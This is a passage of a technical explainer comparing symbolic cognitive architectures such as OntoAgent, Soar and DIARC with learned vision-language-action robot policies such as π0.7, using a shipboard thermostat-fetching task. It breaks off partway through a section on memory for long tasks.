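# Symbolic Cognitive Architectures and Learned Policies for Robots That Plan Over Long Horizons

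## Two ways to build a robot that plans

A robot carrying out a task with many steps must repeatedly decide what to do next. Robotics has two broad traditions for this. In a symbolic system, people write down explicit knowledge about objects, actions and consequences, and a program reasons over it to pick each step. In a learned system, a neural network trained on recorded examples turns what the robot senses into actions. Many robots combine the two, and the disagreement is then about which part should control the other. This disagreement is sharpest for robots that work beside people, where a bad choice can injure someone and people nearby will want to know why the robot made it.

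In *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) demonstrate HARMONIC, their system for robots in human teams, on a maintenance job aboard a ship. A mechanic, Daniel, tells the robot that the engine is overheating. The robot offers two possible causes, a blocked pipe and a faulty thermostat. Daniel asks it to look further, and the service log, which has 16 entries covering two years, indicates that the thermostat is too old. Daniel sends the robot for a new one. The robot has no description of the part, so it asks what the thermostat looks like. It then goes to the stores, finds the part, picks it up, brings it back and puts it down. The researchers ran the job with a ground vehicle in a simulated ship and with a real arm on a tabletop.

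Each step is ordinary, but the task is difficult because later steps depend on earlier ones having worked. Roboticists call this a long-horizon task. The robot has to question Daniel before it searches, and search before it grasps the part. It has to remember his description until its camera faces a shelf, and also remember where the stores are and where he is standing. Without the description, it may come back with the wrong part. The demonstration goes smoothly, but in a real engine room the shelf might be empty or the part might slip from the gripper, and the robot would then have to work out which results of its earlier steps still hold. *HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of making a pizza, where the oven must reach temperature before baking starts and a missing ingredient disrupts the plan.

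### The basic terms

A skill is a reusable behaviour, programmed or learned, such as picking up an object. *Atomic Policy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that each skill have a completion condition. For example, picking up a cube is complete when the camera shows the cube grasped and lifted. Without such a condition, whatever directs the skills cannot tell when the next one may start.

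A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and reasoning processes that uses explicitly represented knowledge to make a robot's decisions. The knowledge can change from job to job. HARMONIC's architecture, OntoAgent, includes a model of how the things in its domain relate, scripts for multi-step procedures, and a record of past events.

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network trained on data, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Since about 2023, the most prominent kind has been the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs motor commands. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains that developers make a VLA by taking a network already trained on pictures and text and training it further to produce robot actions. VLAs are often end-to-end policies, which go from sensors to motor commands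 with no separate planner, but a VLA can also serve as a skill that a planner calls.

Symbolic robots have long been weak at grounding, which means linking a symbol such as "thermostat" to what the sensors register. Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics* that a correct plan can still fail because its symbols are too coarse for the robot's setting. In the ship demonstration, Oruganti and colleagues avoided most of this problem by putting QR codes on the objects, which gave the robot each object's features. This simplification is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but it makes the demonstration weak evidence about an ordinary storeroom full of unlabelled parts.

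The last two terms describe how a robot executes a plan. Execution is open loop if the robot does not use new observations along the way, and closed loop if it uses them to correct its actions. Both symbolic systems and learned policies can work either way. A symbolic plan may run without checks or with a check after every step. A learned policy can be closed loop in its movements, using new images to correct the path of its gripper, but open loop across the stages of a task, with no check on whether the previous stage succeeded.

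### Origins

The symbolic tradition goes back to Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972 and which the Computer History Museum describes as the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. Shakey was a motorised vehicle with a television camera and a radio link to a large computer, and it pushed boxes between rooms. Its planner, STRIPS, searched for a chain of actions leading to the goal. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), written before the program was finished, describes each action by its preconditions and effects, a form now known as an operator. Execution was already closed loop. In the project documents collected in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a program named PLANEX compares the plan with the robot's current model of the world after every action, and can go back to an earlier step, skip ahead, or return the problem to STRIPS. The researchers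 made perception easier by simplifying Shakey's surroundings, much as the QR codes on the thermostat do half a century later. They painted the objects in uniform red, grey or white, kept the lighting even and chose floor tiles without visible markings.

Soar in the 1980s and ACT-R in the 1990s aimed to explain thinking in general, not only planning, and ACT-R was modelled closely on human psychology. Robo-Soar connected Soar to an industrial arm in 1991, and ACT-R/E, an embodied version of ACT-R, followed in 2013. Another architecture, DIARC, was developed around spoken dialogue between people and robots. Oruganti and colleagues, who have a competing system, criticise Soar for the manual work needed to connect it to sensors and motors, and ACT-R for a reasoning cycle paced to human speed.

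Large robot policies date from about 2022. Google's RT-1 controlled robots by predicting the next token, much as a language model predicts the next word. Google then trained RT-2, a far larger network announced in July 2023, to turn what it had learned from pictures and text into robot actions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2's place in robotics to GPT-3's among language models. The company Physical Intelligence followed with π0, which generates continuous movements, and then π0.5, published in April 2025 and still a common starting point for other teams in late 2026.

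### A range of designs

What picks a robot's next step and what produces its motion vary separately, so describing each is more accurate than calling the whole robot symbolic or learned.

Near one end, people supply the knowledge both for choosing steps and for carrying them out. Shakey and robots running Soar, ACT-R/E or DIARC in their usual form belong here. HARMONIC in the ship job is close by. OntoAgent picks the steps, and behaviour trees, which are hand-designed hierarchies of checks and actions, carry them out, though HARMONIC's skill library also has room for learned policies and VLAs, and a language model helps choose between alternative wordings when the robot speaks. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a Soar agent would consult a large language model for common-sense knowledge and check the answers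 against its own knowledge of the situation. Little of this integration had been done on the group's robot system when the paper was written. The drawback of all these designs is that people have to supply the knowledge, and Oruganti and colleagues name the need to keep expanding it as HARMONIC's core limitation.

*Atomic Policy* uses a symbolic planner to choose the steps and learned policies to carry them out. Given the instruction to put a blue cube in a drawer and close it, a vision-language model turns the camera image into a list of symbolic facts and the instruction into a symbolic goal. A solver then uses operators written in PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems, to find a six-step plan: grasp the handle, open the drawer, pick up the cube, place it, grasp the handle again and close the drawer. A vision-language model checks each stage to determine whether to continue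 it, move to the next or replan. If the drawer is already open, the new plan can skip opening it. Somebody still has to write the operators, which Kamale and Berenson (2026), in *PDDL-ART*, call a significant bottleneck. They have a vision-language model draft the planning description from a single demonstration, and their test tasks include engine maintenance.

Other designs drop the solver and let a language model direct the skills. SayCan (2022) scores each skill by its estimated chance of success, which ties the language model's proposals to what the robot can do. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recounts how Inner Monologue adds feedback by putting reports of success, descriptions of the scene and comments from people back into the model's text. The system in *From Language to Action* (2026) leaves planning, memory and recovery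 entirely to the language model, which calls actions such as Look-Around and Move-To as tools. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* describes a similar loop on two physical robots. LLM-Modulo falls between these designs and the symbolic planners because the language model proposes a plan and separate programs verify it.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compared ten historical architectures with modern language-model agents and found that the newer systems have working versions of much of the older designs' adaptive memory and failure recovery, often developed independently.

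At the far end of the range, a single network does everything; the usual examples are RT-2, OpenVLA and π0. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) calls such models "flat", in contrast to hierarchical systems, in which a vision-language model plans and passes instructions to a VLA. The same model can be used in either way. Zhang and colleagues run π0.5 both end to end on the whole instruction and one stage at a time beneath their planner. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes an entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, that uses both approaches. The team trained a policy based on π0.5 and routed 14 tasks to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, having found that the language model could solve some tasks that the policy could not.

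The flat design suits the ship job poorly. A network that outputs only motor commands cannot ask Daniel what the part looks like, and if the instruction is only to fetch a thermostat, the network has to work out the current stage and target by itself during execution. Oruganti and colleagues exclude VLAs from their comparison, saying that VLAs bypass this kind of reasoning altogether.

### What each side claims

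Advocates of symbolic systems claim that these systems produce long plans that "execute reliably, deterministically, and transparently", as Oruganti and colleagues put it. A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same input and internal state. It is transparent if someone can reconstruct which inputs, knowledge and rules led to a decision, for example by tracing a command to search the stores back to a particular entry in the knowledge base. Ugur and colleagues, who are interested in combining the two traditions, agree that a symbolic system's reasoning steps can be explained and proved. However, they say that small changes in the robot's body, surroundings or task make such a system fragile if its designers did not foresee them.

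Learned policies are said to cope with situations nobody modelled, to be dexterous, and to improve with data. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* credits VLAs with unprecedented generalisation to tasks and environments they were not specifically trained for. Zhang and colleagues observe that hand-programmed movements can struggle with complex grasps, tight placements and hinged or sliding objects, while policies trained on demonstrations acquire fine motor control. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) states that a broadly trained model substantially reduces the examples and effort needed for a new task or robot. The company was announcing access to its own models, and the strongest statements for OntoAgent likewise come from its developers. They also say that OntoAgent can improve without retraining, as people add to its knowledge base.

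These claims conflict less than the tone of the debate suggests, because all of them could be true of different parts of the same robot. The claims for symbolic architectures are mostly about choosing steps, and those for learned policies are largely about carrying them out in a world that does not match anyone's description of it.

### Success, repeatability, explainability and safety

Much of the argument confuses several properties, including task success, repeatability and determinism. Task success is the share of attempts that reach the goal, which in this example is delivering a new thermostat to Daniel. Repeatability is whether the robot does the same thing when the same situation recurs. Determinism helps with repeatability but does not guarantee it, because two camera images of the same shelf are never quite identical and a deterministic program may respond differently to each.

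Explainability is whether a person can get an understandable account of a decision. Oruganti and colleagues define it on their project page as explanation through traces of the system's processing, so their definition includes traceability. But a system can have either property without the other. A full record of the arithmetic inside a neural network would be a perfect trace, but Daniel would learn nothing from it. A language model might give Daniel a fluent reason that had no bearing on what the robot did.

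A robot is safe if harm to people and equipment stays within acceptable bounds, in failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose the knowledge base lists the wrong shelf for thermostats. The robot will go to that shelf every time and can report the entry that sent it there. Its behavior is repeatable, explainable and probably harmless, but it never fetches a thermostat. A learned policy might succeed in 98 of 100 attempts, taking a slightly different path each time and explaining none of them. Its safety depends almost entirely on what happens in the two failed attempts.

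Oruganti and colleagues similarly argue that a system that checks its preconditions in 60% of trials is "not 60% safe; it is unpredictably unsafe". They are right that an average does not show which trial will go wrong, or how badly. But a robot that checks its preconditions every time is not 100% safe either, because the checks cover only the hazards that someone thought to write down, and they rely on a model of the world that may be out of date. Some of the protection in HARMONIC comes instead from collision avoidance, which runs continuously in the behaviour trees whatever the reasoning layer is doing. The team left the behaviour-tree layer unchanged when it replaced OntoAgent with language models.

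## How a knowledge-based cognitive architecture chooses an action

OntoAgent, the part of HARMONIC that picks the steps in the ship job, pursues goals with stored plans whenever possible (English and Nirenburg, 2020). It seldom searches for a plan as Shakey's STRIPS did. If no stored plan leads to the goal, its first option is to ask someone for help. Most of the work in a decision therefore goes into interpreting the situation, finding the right stored plan and checking whether the robot can carry it out yet.

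### The four knowledge stores

The ontology describes kinds of objects and events in the world and how they relate. It has about 9,000 concepts, each with around 15 properties. *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence* (McShane, English and Nirenburg, 2022) gives the entry for surgery as an example. Whoever performs the surgery is by default a surgeon, more generally a physician, and in unusual cases any human. The agent can therefore start with a sensible assumption and relax it when it proves wrong. Concepts also inherit properties from more general ones, so someone adding a new kind of device does not have to repeat what is true of all devices.

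OntoAgent stores procedural knowledge as scripts, which set out the steps of a task with their preconditions, results and any alternative routes. Metascripts are procedures for dealing with problems in a plan, such as missing information. Episodic memory holds past events and facts about particular things, including where the ship's stores are. The situation model is the agent's current representation of the task, and OntoAgent updates it whenever someone speaks or the sensors detect something. A separate lexicon links about 30,000 English word senses to concepts in the ontology.

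### Diagnosing the engine

When Daniel reports that the engine is overheating, OntoAgent converts his sentence into a text meaning representation, a structure made of ontology concepts. Oruganti and colleagues print the full version, which in simplified form is:

```
DESCRIBE-MECHANICAL-PROBLEM
    agent:        the speaker
    beneficiary:  the robot
    theme:        OVERHEAT
                      theme: ENGINE (the one in this room)
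```

The scene contains only one engine, so OntoAgent does not have to work out which one Daniel means. The interpretation only needs to be deep, precise and confident enough to support reasoning about action, a standard that McShane and Nirenburg call "actionability" in *Linguistics for the Age of AI*.

The knowledge base lists overheating as a symptom of malfunction. It also records that fixing a malfunction starts with a diagnosis, and that an assistant's role includes helping with diagnosis. OntoAgent therefore adds a diagnostic goal to its agenda, a ranked list of goals. Each type of goal is linked to the scripts that can achieve it. The diagnostic goal has only one script, and OntoAgent makes a plan by filling in a copy of it with the details of the case. The plan is to search the ontology for causes of overheating and report them. It has no preconditions, so it runs immediately.

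The search finds two possible causes, an obstructed pipe and a thermostat in poor repair. OntoAgent represents them as alternatives with a weight of 0.5 each and generates a sentence that presents both to Daniel. According to Oruganti and colleagues, the equal weights mean that the evidence does not yet favour either cause. They do not describe calculating the weights from how often pipes and thermostats fail, so 0.5 is better read as a tie than as a measured probability. OntoAgent processes Daniel's next request in a similar way, this time searching the service log, which shows which cause is correct.

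### Finding a gap before acting

Daniel then asks for a new thermostat. OntoAgent represents this as a request to fetch a thermostat whose age is near the bottom of a scale, retrieves the fetching script, and makes a plan from it. Before executing a step, it checks the step's preconditions against the situation model. One precondition is that the robot knows what the part looks like, but the situation model contains no such description. OntoAgent therefore looks for a metascript that could satisfy the precondition and finds one for requesting information from a teammate. Daniel answers, OntoAgent adds his answer to the situation model, and the plan resumes.

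The developers call this metacognition, which *Metacognition in Content-Centric Computational Cognitive C4 Modeling* (Nirenburg, McShane and Oruganti, 2025) describes as a necessary part of perceiving, interpreting, storing and using information. In the ship job, OntoAgent simply compares what the plan requires with what the situation model contains. This simple check has the advantage of not relying on the agent to estimate its own confidence, but it can reveal a gap only if the script has a place for the missing information.

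An unmet precondition can also lead to a physical action. In an example from English and Nirenburg, a man suggests to a robot that they build a chair. The first step, fixing two dowels together, requires the robot to be holding a screwdriver. It isn't holding one, so OntoAgent makes that a subgoal and finds a stored plan for picking something up, which has the needed effect. The camera has registered a red screwdriver on the table in front of the robot and a green one on a shelf far to the left. OntoAgent chooses the red one because it is nearer, using distance as its only criterion. Much like STRIPS, OntoAgent works back from a needed effect to an action that produces it, but it does so for only one missing condition at a time. The 2020 version had no full planner for cases that the stored plans didn't cover.

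### From the plan to the motors

The robot can get to the stores with either of two commands. WAYPOINT drives it to stored coordinates, but OntoAgent must monitor the perception data and send a stop command when the thermostat comes into view. By the time OntoAgent has processed the data and sent the command, the robot has passed the thermostat. SEARCH leaves both the looking and the stopping to the faster layer below. OntoAgent picks SEARCH because its script records which layer must watch for the thermostat under each command.

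Oruganti and colleagues fairly call this consequence-based action selection, although the person who wrote the script had already worked out the consequences and OntoAgent applied the result. This is sensible engineering, but the ship job does not test the harder problem of foreseeing what an unfamiliar command will do.

A translation layer writes the chosen command onto a blackboard, a shared table of variables that the behaviour trees read. A behaviour tree repeatedly checks its branches from left to right and runs the first one that applies. Oruganti and colleagues put collision avoidance on the far left, followed by the robot's own needs, commands from OntoAgent, and fallback behaviours such as random exploration. The search for a thermostat continues only while no branch further left applies, so if someone steps in front of the vehicle, collision avoidance takes over.

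During the search, the robot stops at anything that resembles a thermostat and sends the object's features to OntoAgent. OntoAgent turns them into a vision meaning representation, the visual counterpart of the structure it made from Daniel's sentence. It then compares the features with his description and tells the robot to pick up the object only if they match.

### The same decision in Soar, ACT-R/E and DIARC

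Soar's closest equivalent to the precondition check is the impasse. In Soar, rules propose operators, further rules express preferences among them, and the architecture selects one. If the rules propose no operator, or the preferences do not determine which one to select, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. It can use any of its knowledge to do this, including an internal simulation of an action's effects, and it can store the result as a new rule so that the same impasse does not recur. An impasse can arise in a situation nobody foresaw, which is an advantage over a list of preconditions in a script. But a Soar robot with a rule that sends it straight to the stores would meet no impasse and would leave without asking what the thermostat looks like. Both systems would depend on someone having written down that the description matters.

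ACT-R fires one rule at a time, each taking about 50 milliseconds, because that pace fits experiments on people. Oruganti and colleagues acknowledge that ACT-R/E's model of human thinking, which includes fatigue and error, helps a robot work with a human partner. But 20 decisions a second is too slow for controlling motors, which often need hundreds of corrections a second. In *Adding a Cognitive Architecture to ROS 2 for Interactive Task Learning*, Lopitz, Sievers and Russwinkel avoided this problem on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot4, by leaving perception and movement to ordinary robot software. They used ACT-R only to remember obstacles and to choose between a short route and a cautious one. This divides the work much as HARMONIC does.

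DIARC consists of components that run in parallel, including several for spoken dialogue. *Going Cognitive*, by Frasca, Han and colleagues, describes how its goal manager receives a goal, often from a spoken instruction, and looks for a script that achieves it. If there is none, DIARC calls a task planner, whereas OntoAgent would first ask a person. DIARC's scripts list conditions that must hold before, during and after an action. If a condition for starting or continuing an action fails, execution stops, and the dialogue components can tell the user. Oruganti and colleagues object that DIARC has no explicit metacognition and no formal ontology to support diagnosis. The second objection matters for the engine, but for fetching the part, a DIARC script with the right precondition could presumably come close to what OntoAgent does.

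### A cognitive architecture against custom software

Few experiments have compared a robot running a cognitive architecture with the same robot running without one. Frasca and colleagues presented such a comparison at the robotics conference IROS in 2020. They started from software that had won second prize in FetchIt!, a 2019 competition in which a mobile robot with one arm assembles a kit of parts in an arena three metres square. The robot collects two screws, two gears and the two halves of a gearbox, puts them in the correct compartments of a caddy, and carries it to an inspection table. The researchers used DIARC in place of the component that held the sequence of steps, and left the programs for seeing, grasping and driving unchanged.

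A person taught DIARC the task once by speaking to it, and each system then did the task 15 times. The hybrid took 16.27 minutes on average and the custom software 16.15, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both completed every run, although an operator stepped in once when the robot got stuck while running the hybrid. The hybrid used about 55% of the processor, compared with 30% for the custom software. The researchers traced the excess to the speech recogniser, and it disappeared in 15 further runs with typed instructions, all of which succeeded without help.

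| System | Runs completed | Mean time (minutes) | Processor use | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom software | 15 of 15 | 16.15 | 30% | 0 |
| DIARC hybrid, spoken instructions | 15 of 15 | 16.27 | 55% | 1 |
| DIARC hybrid, typed instructions | 15 of 15 | 15.90 | 30% | 0 |

Developers of both systems co-wrote the paper, which makes a bias towards either one less likely. They conclude that the cognitive layer did not reduce performance, which is reasonable for this task. The experiment cannot show that the layer makes a robot more reliable, because both versions used the same skills and recovery routines and neither failed a run. Fifteen successes out of 15 are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 18%. DIARC did add flexibility. In a demonstration, the instructor asked the robot to describe the task, told it to fetch a second large gear instead of the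 small one, and heard it read back the corrected steps. With the custom software, a programmer would have had to make that change.

### The cost of writing the knowledge

In the FetchIt! test, a person could teach the task by talking because the skills already existed and the researchers had added the relevant words to DIARC's dictionary. OntoAgent needs much more groundwork. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) reports that OntoAgent's ontology took three decades to build. It has about 9,000 concepts, the same round figure that McShane and colleagues gave in 2022. The lexicon has grown faster, from the roughly 25,000 word senses that Oruganti and colleagues reported in 2024. Some of the difference in growth is deliberate, since the group reuses an existing concept whenever it is good enough for the task.

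The number of concepts is also a poor measure of how many jobs the robot can do, because jobs require scripts. McShane and colleagues say that scripts require far more sophisticated work than basic concepts do. The amount of knowledge a robot needs also depends on its role. In HARMONIC's second demonstration, a ground vehicle and a drone look for lost keys in a simulated apartment. Oruganti and colleagues gave the vehicle the deeper knowledge base because it leads the team, sets the goals and talks to the human.

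Large knowledge bases take time to consult. John Laird, who leads Soar's development, has pointed to a trade-off between how much knowledge an agent stores and how efficiently it can retrieve that knowledge. English and Nirenburg accept that matching human response times will be harder for their agents than for systems with less knowledge. They address this partly by storing plans, since retrieving a stored plan is faster than searching for a new one.

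McShane and colleagues reply that writing knowledge by hand looks hopeless only if one insists on covering a subject completely from the start. They write small fragments that many scripts can share, such as the expectation that an answer follows a yes-or-no question. They also point out that machine learning has often relied on people to label data, work that its advocates tend to overlook. This is a fair point about robots too, because learned policies need demonstrations that people usually record by operating a robot by hand, although these people don't need to know how to write an ontology.

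In their newest work, Nirenburg and colleagues have a language model write much of the knowledge OntoAgent needs. They gave OntoAgent a nine-sentence text about replacing a fuse on a ship. The agent's language analyser flagged six unknown words, including "fuse", and two known words used in senses it lacked. Claude 4.5 then used the ontology, the lexicon and the partly analysed text to propose nine dictionary entries and two new concepts, all of which passed a check for consistency with the ontology.

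This is encouraging for a first trial, but the researchers say they have not measured accuracy at scale. The language model carried out every step in this experiment, including constraint checks that the researchers would like symbolic programs to handle. Such checks can also miss errors. For example, the entry for "fuse" maps to the existing concept of a circuit breaker, with some added constraints. This is consistent with the ontology because both are physical objects that belong in a power panel, but the text was about replacing a fuse, and a tripped breaker is reset rather than replaced. A person who knows the equipment still has to review the entries.

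### Grounding, change and Brooks's objection

Three older objections to symbolic systems would apply even if the knowledge cost nothing to write.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never gets from the symbols to the things they stand for. OntoAgent's concept of a thermostat has the same difficulty, since its properties are further concepts. The design includes what McShane and colleagues call an opticon, which links camera input to concepts as the lexicon links words to concepts. In their demonstrations up to 2022, however, they had coded the vision processing by hand. In the ship job, the printed QR codes provided the link between camera input and concepts. Oruganti and colleagues say that visual recognition was not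 central to their study and that they plan to use a learned system for it. This plan is reasonable, since image-recognition networks can now label many ordinary objects, but it would make OntoAgent's decisions depend on a learned component, including its errors.

Grounding involves tracking the robot's own position as well as recognising objects. The robot that Lopitz and colleagues built kept a grid map and assumed that it always moved exactly 30 centimetres and turned exactly 90 or 180 degrees. Its wheels slipped, so its real position drifted away from its position on the grid. It then bumped into obstacles that the map placed elsewhere, and it recorded some of these collisions as facts about the obstacles, although the error was in its own estimated location. Its reasoning worked as designed, but from false premises. The researchers attribute these errors to a model that could not represent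 uncertainty about position.

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is that a logical account of an action has to specify everything the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. A program reasoning in strict logic cannot assume that moving a thermostat leaves the colour of the engine the same unless someone has written that down. With many actions and many facts, the list becomes very long. STRIPS avoided this by assuming that anything not listed in an operator's effects stays the same. OntoAgent's plans likewise list the changes to make to the situation model after a successful action.

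The convention covers only the robot's own actions. If someone else moves the thermostat while the robot is on its way, the robot can correct its model only by looking again. Oruganti and colleagues use "frame problem" more loosely, for the delay that makes a robot under WAYPOINT overshoot its target. This is a timing problem, and giving the job to a faster layer solves it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further in the late 1980s and early 1990s, arguing that a robot should not keep a detailed symbolic model at all, because it can always sense the world itself, which is never out of date. In his view, systems like Shakey had looked capable only because researchers had simplified the surroundings and done the hard work of abstraction themselves. Brooks built robots with no central planner, using layers of simple behaviours that each connected sensors to motors fairly directly.

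The drifting TurtleBot and the QR codes in the ship job both illustrate Brooks's point. The usual reply is that some tasks depend on things the robot cannot currently sense. A robot in the corridor cannot sense what Daniel said about the thermostat or where the stores are, so it has to store that information in some form. Brooks's argument does apply to part of HARMONIC, which avoids collisions reactively. His argument is strongest for movement and weakest for tasks that depend on memory and conversation.

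### Outside the ontology

When OntoAgent encounters an unknown word, it can infer part of the meaning from the rest of the sentence. Nirenburg and colleagues give the example of someone baking a strudel, from which the agent can conclude that a strudel is a baked good. It can also ask for clarification or wait for the meaning to become clear later in the conversation. If the agent has no plan for a goal, it asks for help. It may try to construct a plan from first principles only if it cannot get help and has enough time.

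All these responses depend on OntoAgent detecting that something is missing, and it cannot detect some gaps. Suppose the engine is overheating because a coolant pump has failed, but the ontology does not list pump failure as a cause. The search still returns the pipe and the thermostat, each with a weight of 0.5. No precondition fails, so nothing prompts OntoAgent to ask a question.

This limits what Oruganti and colleagues can mean when they write that cognitive architectures provide their capabilities "by construction". If the fetching script requires a description of the part, and the software works as designed, OntoAgent will never send the robot to search without one. That guarantee does not cover whether the script lists the right preconditions, whether the ontology is correct and complete, whether the camera has identified the right object, or whether the gripper will hold the part.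 The published support for the design consists mainly of worked demonstrations, and the group also used the ship trace as the reference for its later test of six language models.

English and Nirenburg accept that their agents will make mistakes, as people do, and rely on teammates to correct them. This is reasonable when the teammate is an experienced mechanic, who would probably think of the pump. A trainee who asked the robot for possible causes would hear the same two and might not realise that a third was missing.

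## How a learned policy chooses an action

A learned policy stores its knowledge of shelves and screwdrivers in billions of numerical weights. It produces each movement by running the latest camera images and an instruction through those weights, and has no counterpart to OntoAgent's scripts, preconditions or agenda. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a good example. The company published the design in April 2026, and its list of releases showed no newer model in late October.

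### One control step

When a two-armed robot has to peel vegetables, for example, the *π0.7* model (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt. The images come from up to four cameras, usually one at the front and one on each wrist, with up to six frames from each at one-second intervals. The prompt includes the task, the current subtask, such as picking up the peeler, and the desired speed and quality.

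These inputs go first to the backbone, a vision-language model with four billion parameters that began as Google's Gemma 3. The backbone converts image patches and pieces of text into lists of numbers and repeatedly combines them. The word "peeler" can then change how the network processes the part of the image that shows the peeler.

A smaller network called the action expert, with 860 million parameters, uses the backbone's results to produce an action chunk, which is a sequence of 50 motor commands. Most of the company's robots execute 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a newer chunk, so it responds to new images two or three times a second. Between updates it runs open loop, except that a simple controller keeps the joints on target.

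The robot cannot pause while the network calculates, so the network computes the next chunk of commands while the robot executes the current one. The network also takes the commands not yet carried out as input, which lets the new chunk continue smoothly from them. Ai and colleagues prepared the model for this by simulating delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training.

### Turning noise into a movement

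π0.7 learns mainly by imitation. People operate robots by remote control, and training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the recorded commands as probable as possible:

```
maximise over θ the average of   log π_θ(A | o, C)

A = the recorded chunk of commands
o = the recent images and joint positions
C = the prompt
```

The negative of this average is the imitation-learning loss. It measures how closely the policy matches the recorded behaviour and has no term for whether the vegetable was peeled.

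A network trained to output a single best guess at the chunk by minimising squared error will average demonstrations that differ. If half the demonstrators reached round the left of a bowl and half round the right, the average path runs straight into the bowl. Flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators, can produce either route. Physical Intelligence has used it since its first model, and *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for that model.

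During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk A with random noise ε. A number τ between 0 and 1 sets the proportion, from pure noise at 0 to the clean recording at 1. The network sees the mixture and outputs a direction, v:

```
mixture:   x_τ = τ·A + (1 − τ)·ε
loss:      ‖ v_θ(x_τ, o) − (A − ε) ‖²
```

The loss pushes v towards A − ε, the straight line from the noise to the recording. (Black and colleagues print this difference with the opposite sign, but their formula for generating actions requires the sign given here.) This loss replaces the exact probability above, which a flow-matching network cannot easily calculate.

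When the robot is working, there is no recording to aim for. The action expert starts from pure noise and takes a few steps of size δ in the direction the network gives:

```
x_(τ+δ) = x_τ + δ·v_θ(x_τ, o)
```

Each denoising step adds δ times the direction to the current value. π0 took ten steps and π0.7 takes five, so its δ is 0.2. Suppose that for one joint at one instant, the noise is −0.2 and a suitable command is 0.8. The direction is then the difference, 1.0, and five steps take the value from −0.2 through 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8.

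In practice all 50 commands change together, and the direction of change shifts from step to step. At first the noise is compatible with both routes round the bowl, so the network points towards their average. After a step or two the partly formed movement is closer to one route, and the remaining steps complete that one. Different starting noise can lead to the other route, so runs can differ even when the images are identical.

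The backbone learns from a separate task, predicting the same commands in a compressed, word-like code. The action expert's errors do not change the backbone's weights. Ai and colleagues train the backbone this way because it makes the training more stable.

### Where the order of steps comes from

One second of movement is too short to contain a plan for making coffee. The simplest way for a policy to learn longer sequences is from demonstrations of the whole task. π0.7 goes through the full sequence for taking out the trash, given only that instruction, because its training data include that sequence. The sight of a bin without a bag is then enough to prompt it to fit a new one. This works as long as the scene shows which steps are done, but often it does not, since a washed plate, for example, may look much like an unwashed one.

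A higher-level model or a person can also supply the steps. π0.7's high-level policy has the same architecture but outputs short phrases such as "open the fridge door", which become the subtask in the prompt. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. With only the overall instruction, the robot made some false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person dictated the steps. The company then trained a high-level policy on the dictated instructions, and Ai and colleagues report that the robot did roughly as well on its own as it had with a person dictating.

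Teaching a sequence this way takes little human labor, since nobody has to operate the arms. It is harder to tell how new the task was. After a long search, the company found two episodes in its own data in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data, they cannot always tell which tasks are truly unseen.

Phrases leave out details such as how to grip the fridge handle. A separate model therefore generates images of what the cameras should show at the end of the subtask, and π0.7 takes these subgoal images as further input. The image model generates new ones when the subtask changes or after four seconds. This makes the policy's task easier, because it only has to find the movement that leads from the current image to the subgoal image. Subgoal images were critical to success in one test where the robot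 had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although all its training examples went the other way.

*Coarse-to-Control* (2026) describes a model that plans directly in motor commands. It first predicts a rough outline of the coming movement, then fills in the detailed commands. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, an outline covering 160 time steps raised average success from 96.45% to 97.9%, but success on the suite of long tasks rose only from 94.2% to 95%. The method also came first on three of four real-robot tasks, with 20 trials of each. These results are at best suggestive evidence that the method helps with long tasks.

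None of these sources works like a precondition. If Daniel asked π0.7 for a thermostat, the backbone's training on web images would give it some idea of what thermostats look like, which OntoAgent lacked. But the design would not make the robot stop and ask which thermostat fits this engine unless engineers had trained the high-level policy on examples of asking.

### Memory for tasks longer than ten minutes

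A policy that acts only on the present image cannot tell whether it has already soaped a dish. Feeding it every image since the start would solve this in principle, but the network has only a few hundred milliseconds for each calculation. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, add two kinds of memory to π0.6, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. Multi-Scale Embodied Memory, their name for the method, divides each decision as follows:

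```
high-level policy:  current images + written memory + goal
                    → next subtask + updated written memory

low-level policy:   recent images + next subtask + goal
                    → chunk of motor commands
```

The written memory is a summary in ordinary English that the high-level policy rewrites during the task. After the robot has put a plate in a cabinet and picked up a bowl, for example, the summary mentions both. To create training examples, Torne and colleagues gave a language model the subtasks in each recorded episode, noted which had failed, and asked it to keep only what would matter later. Three bowls of different colours become "three bowls", because their colours no longer matter.

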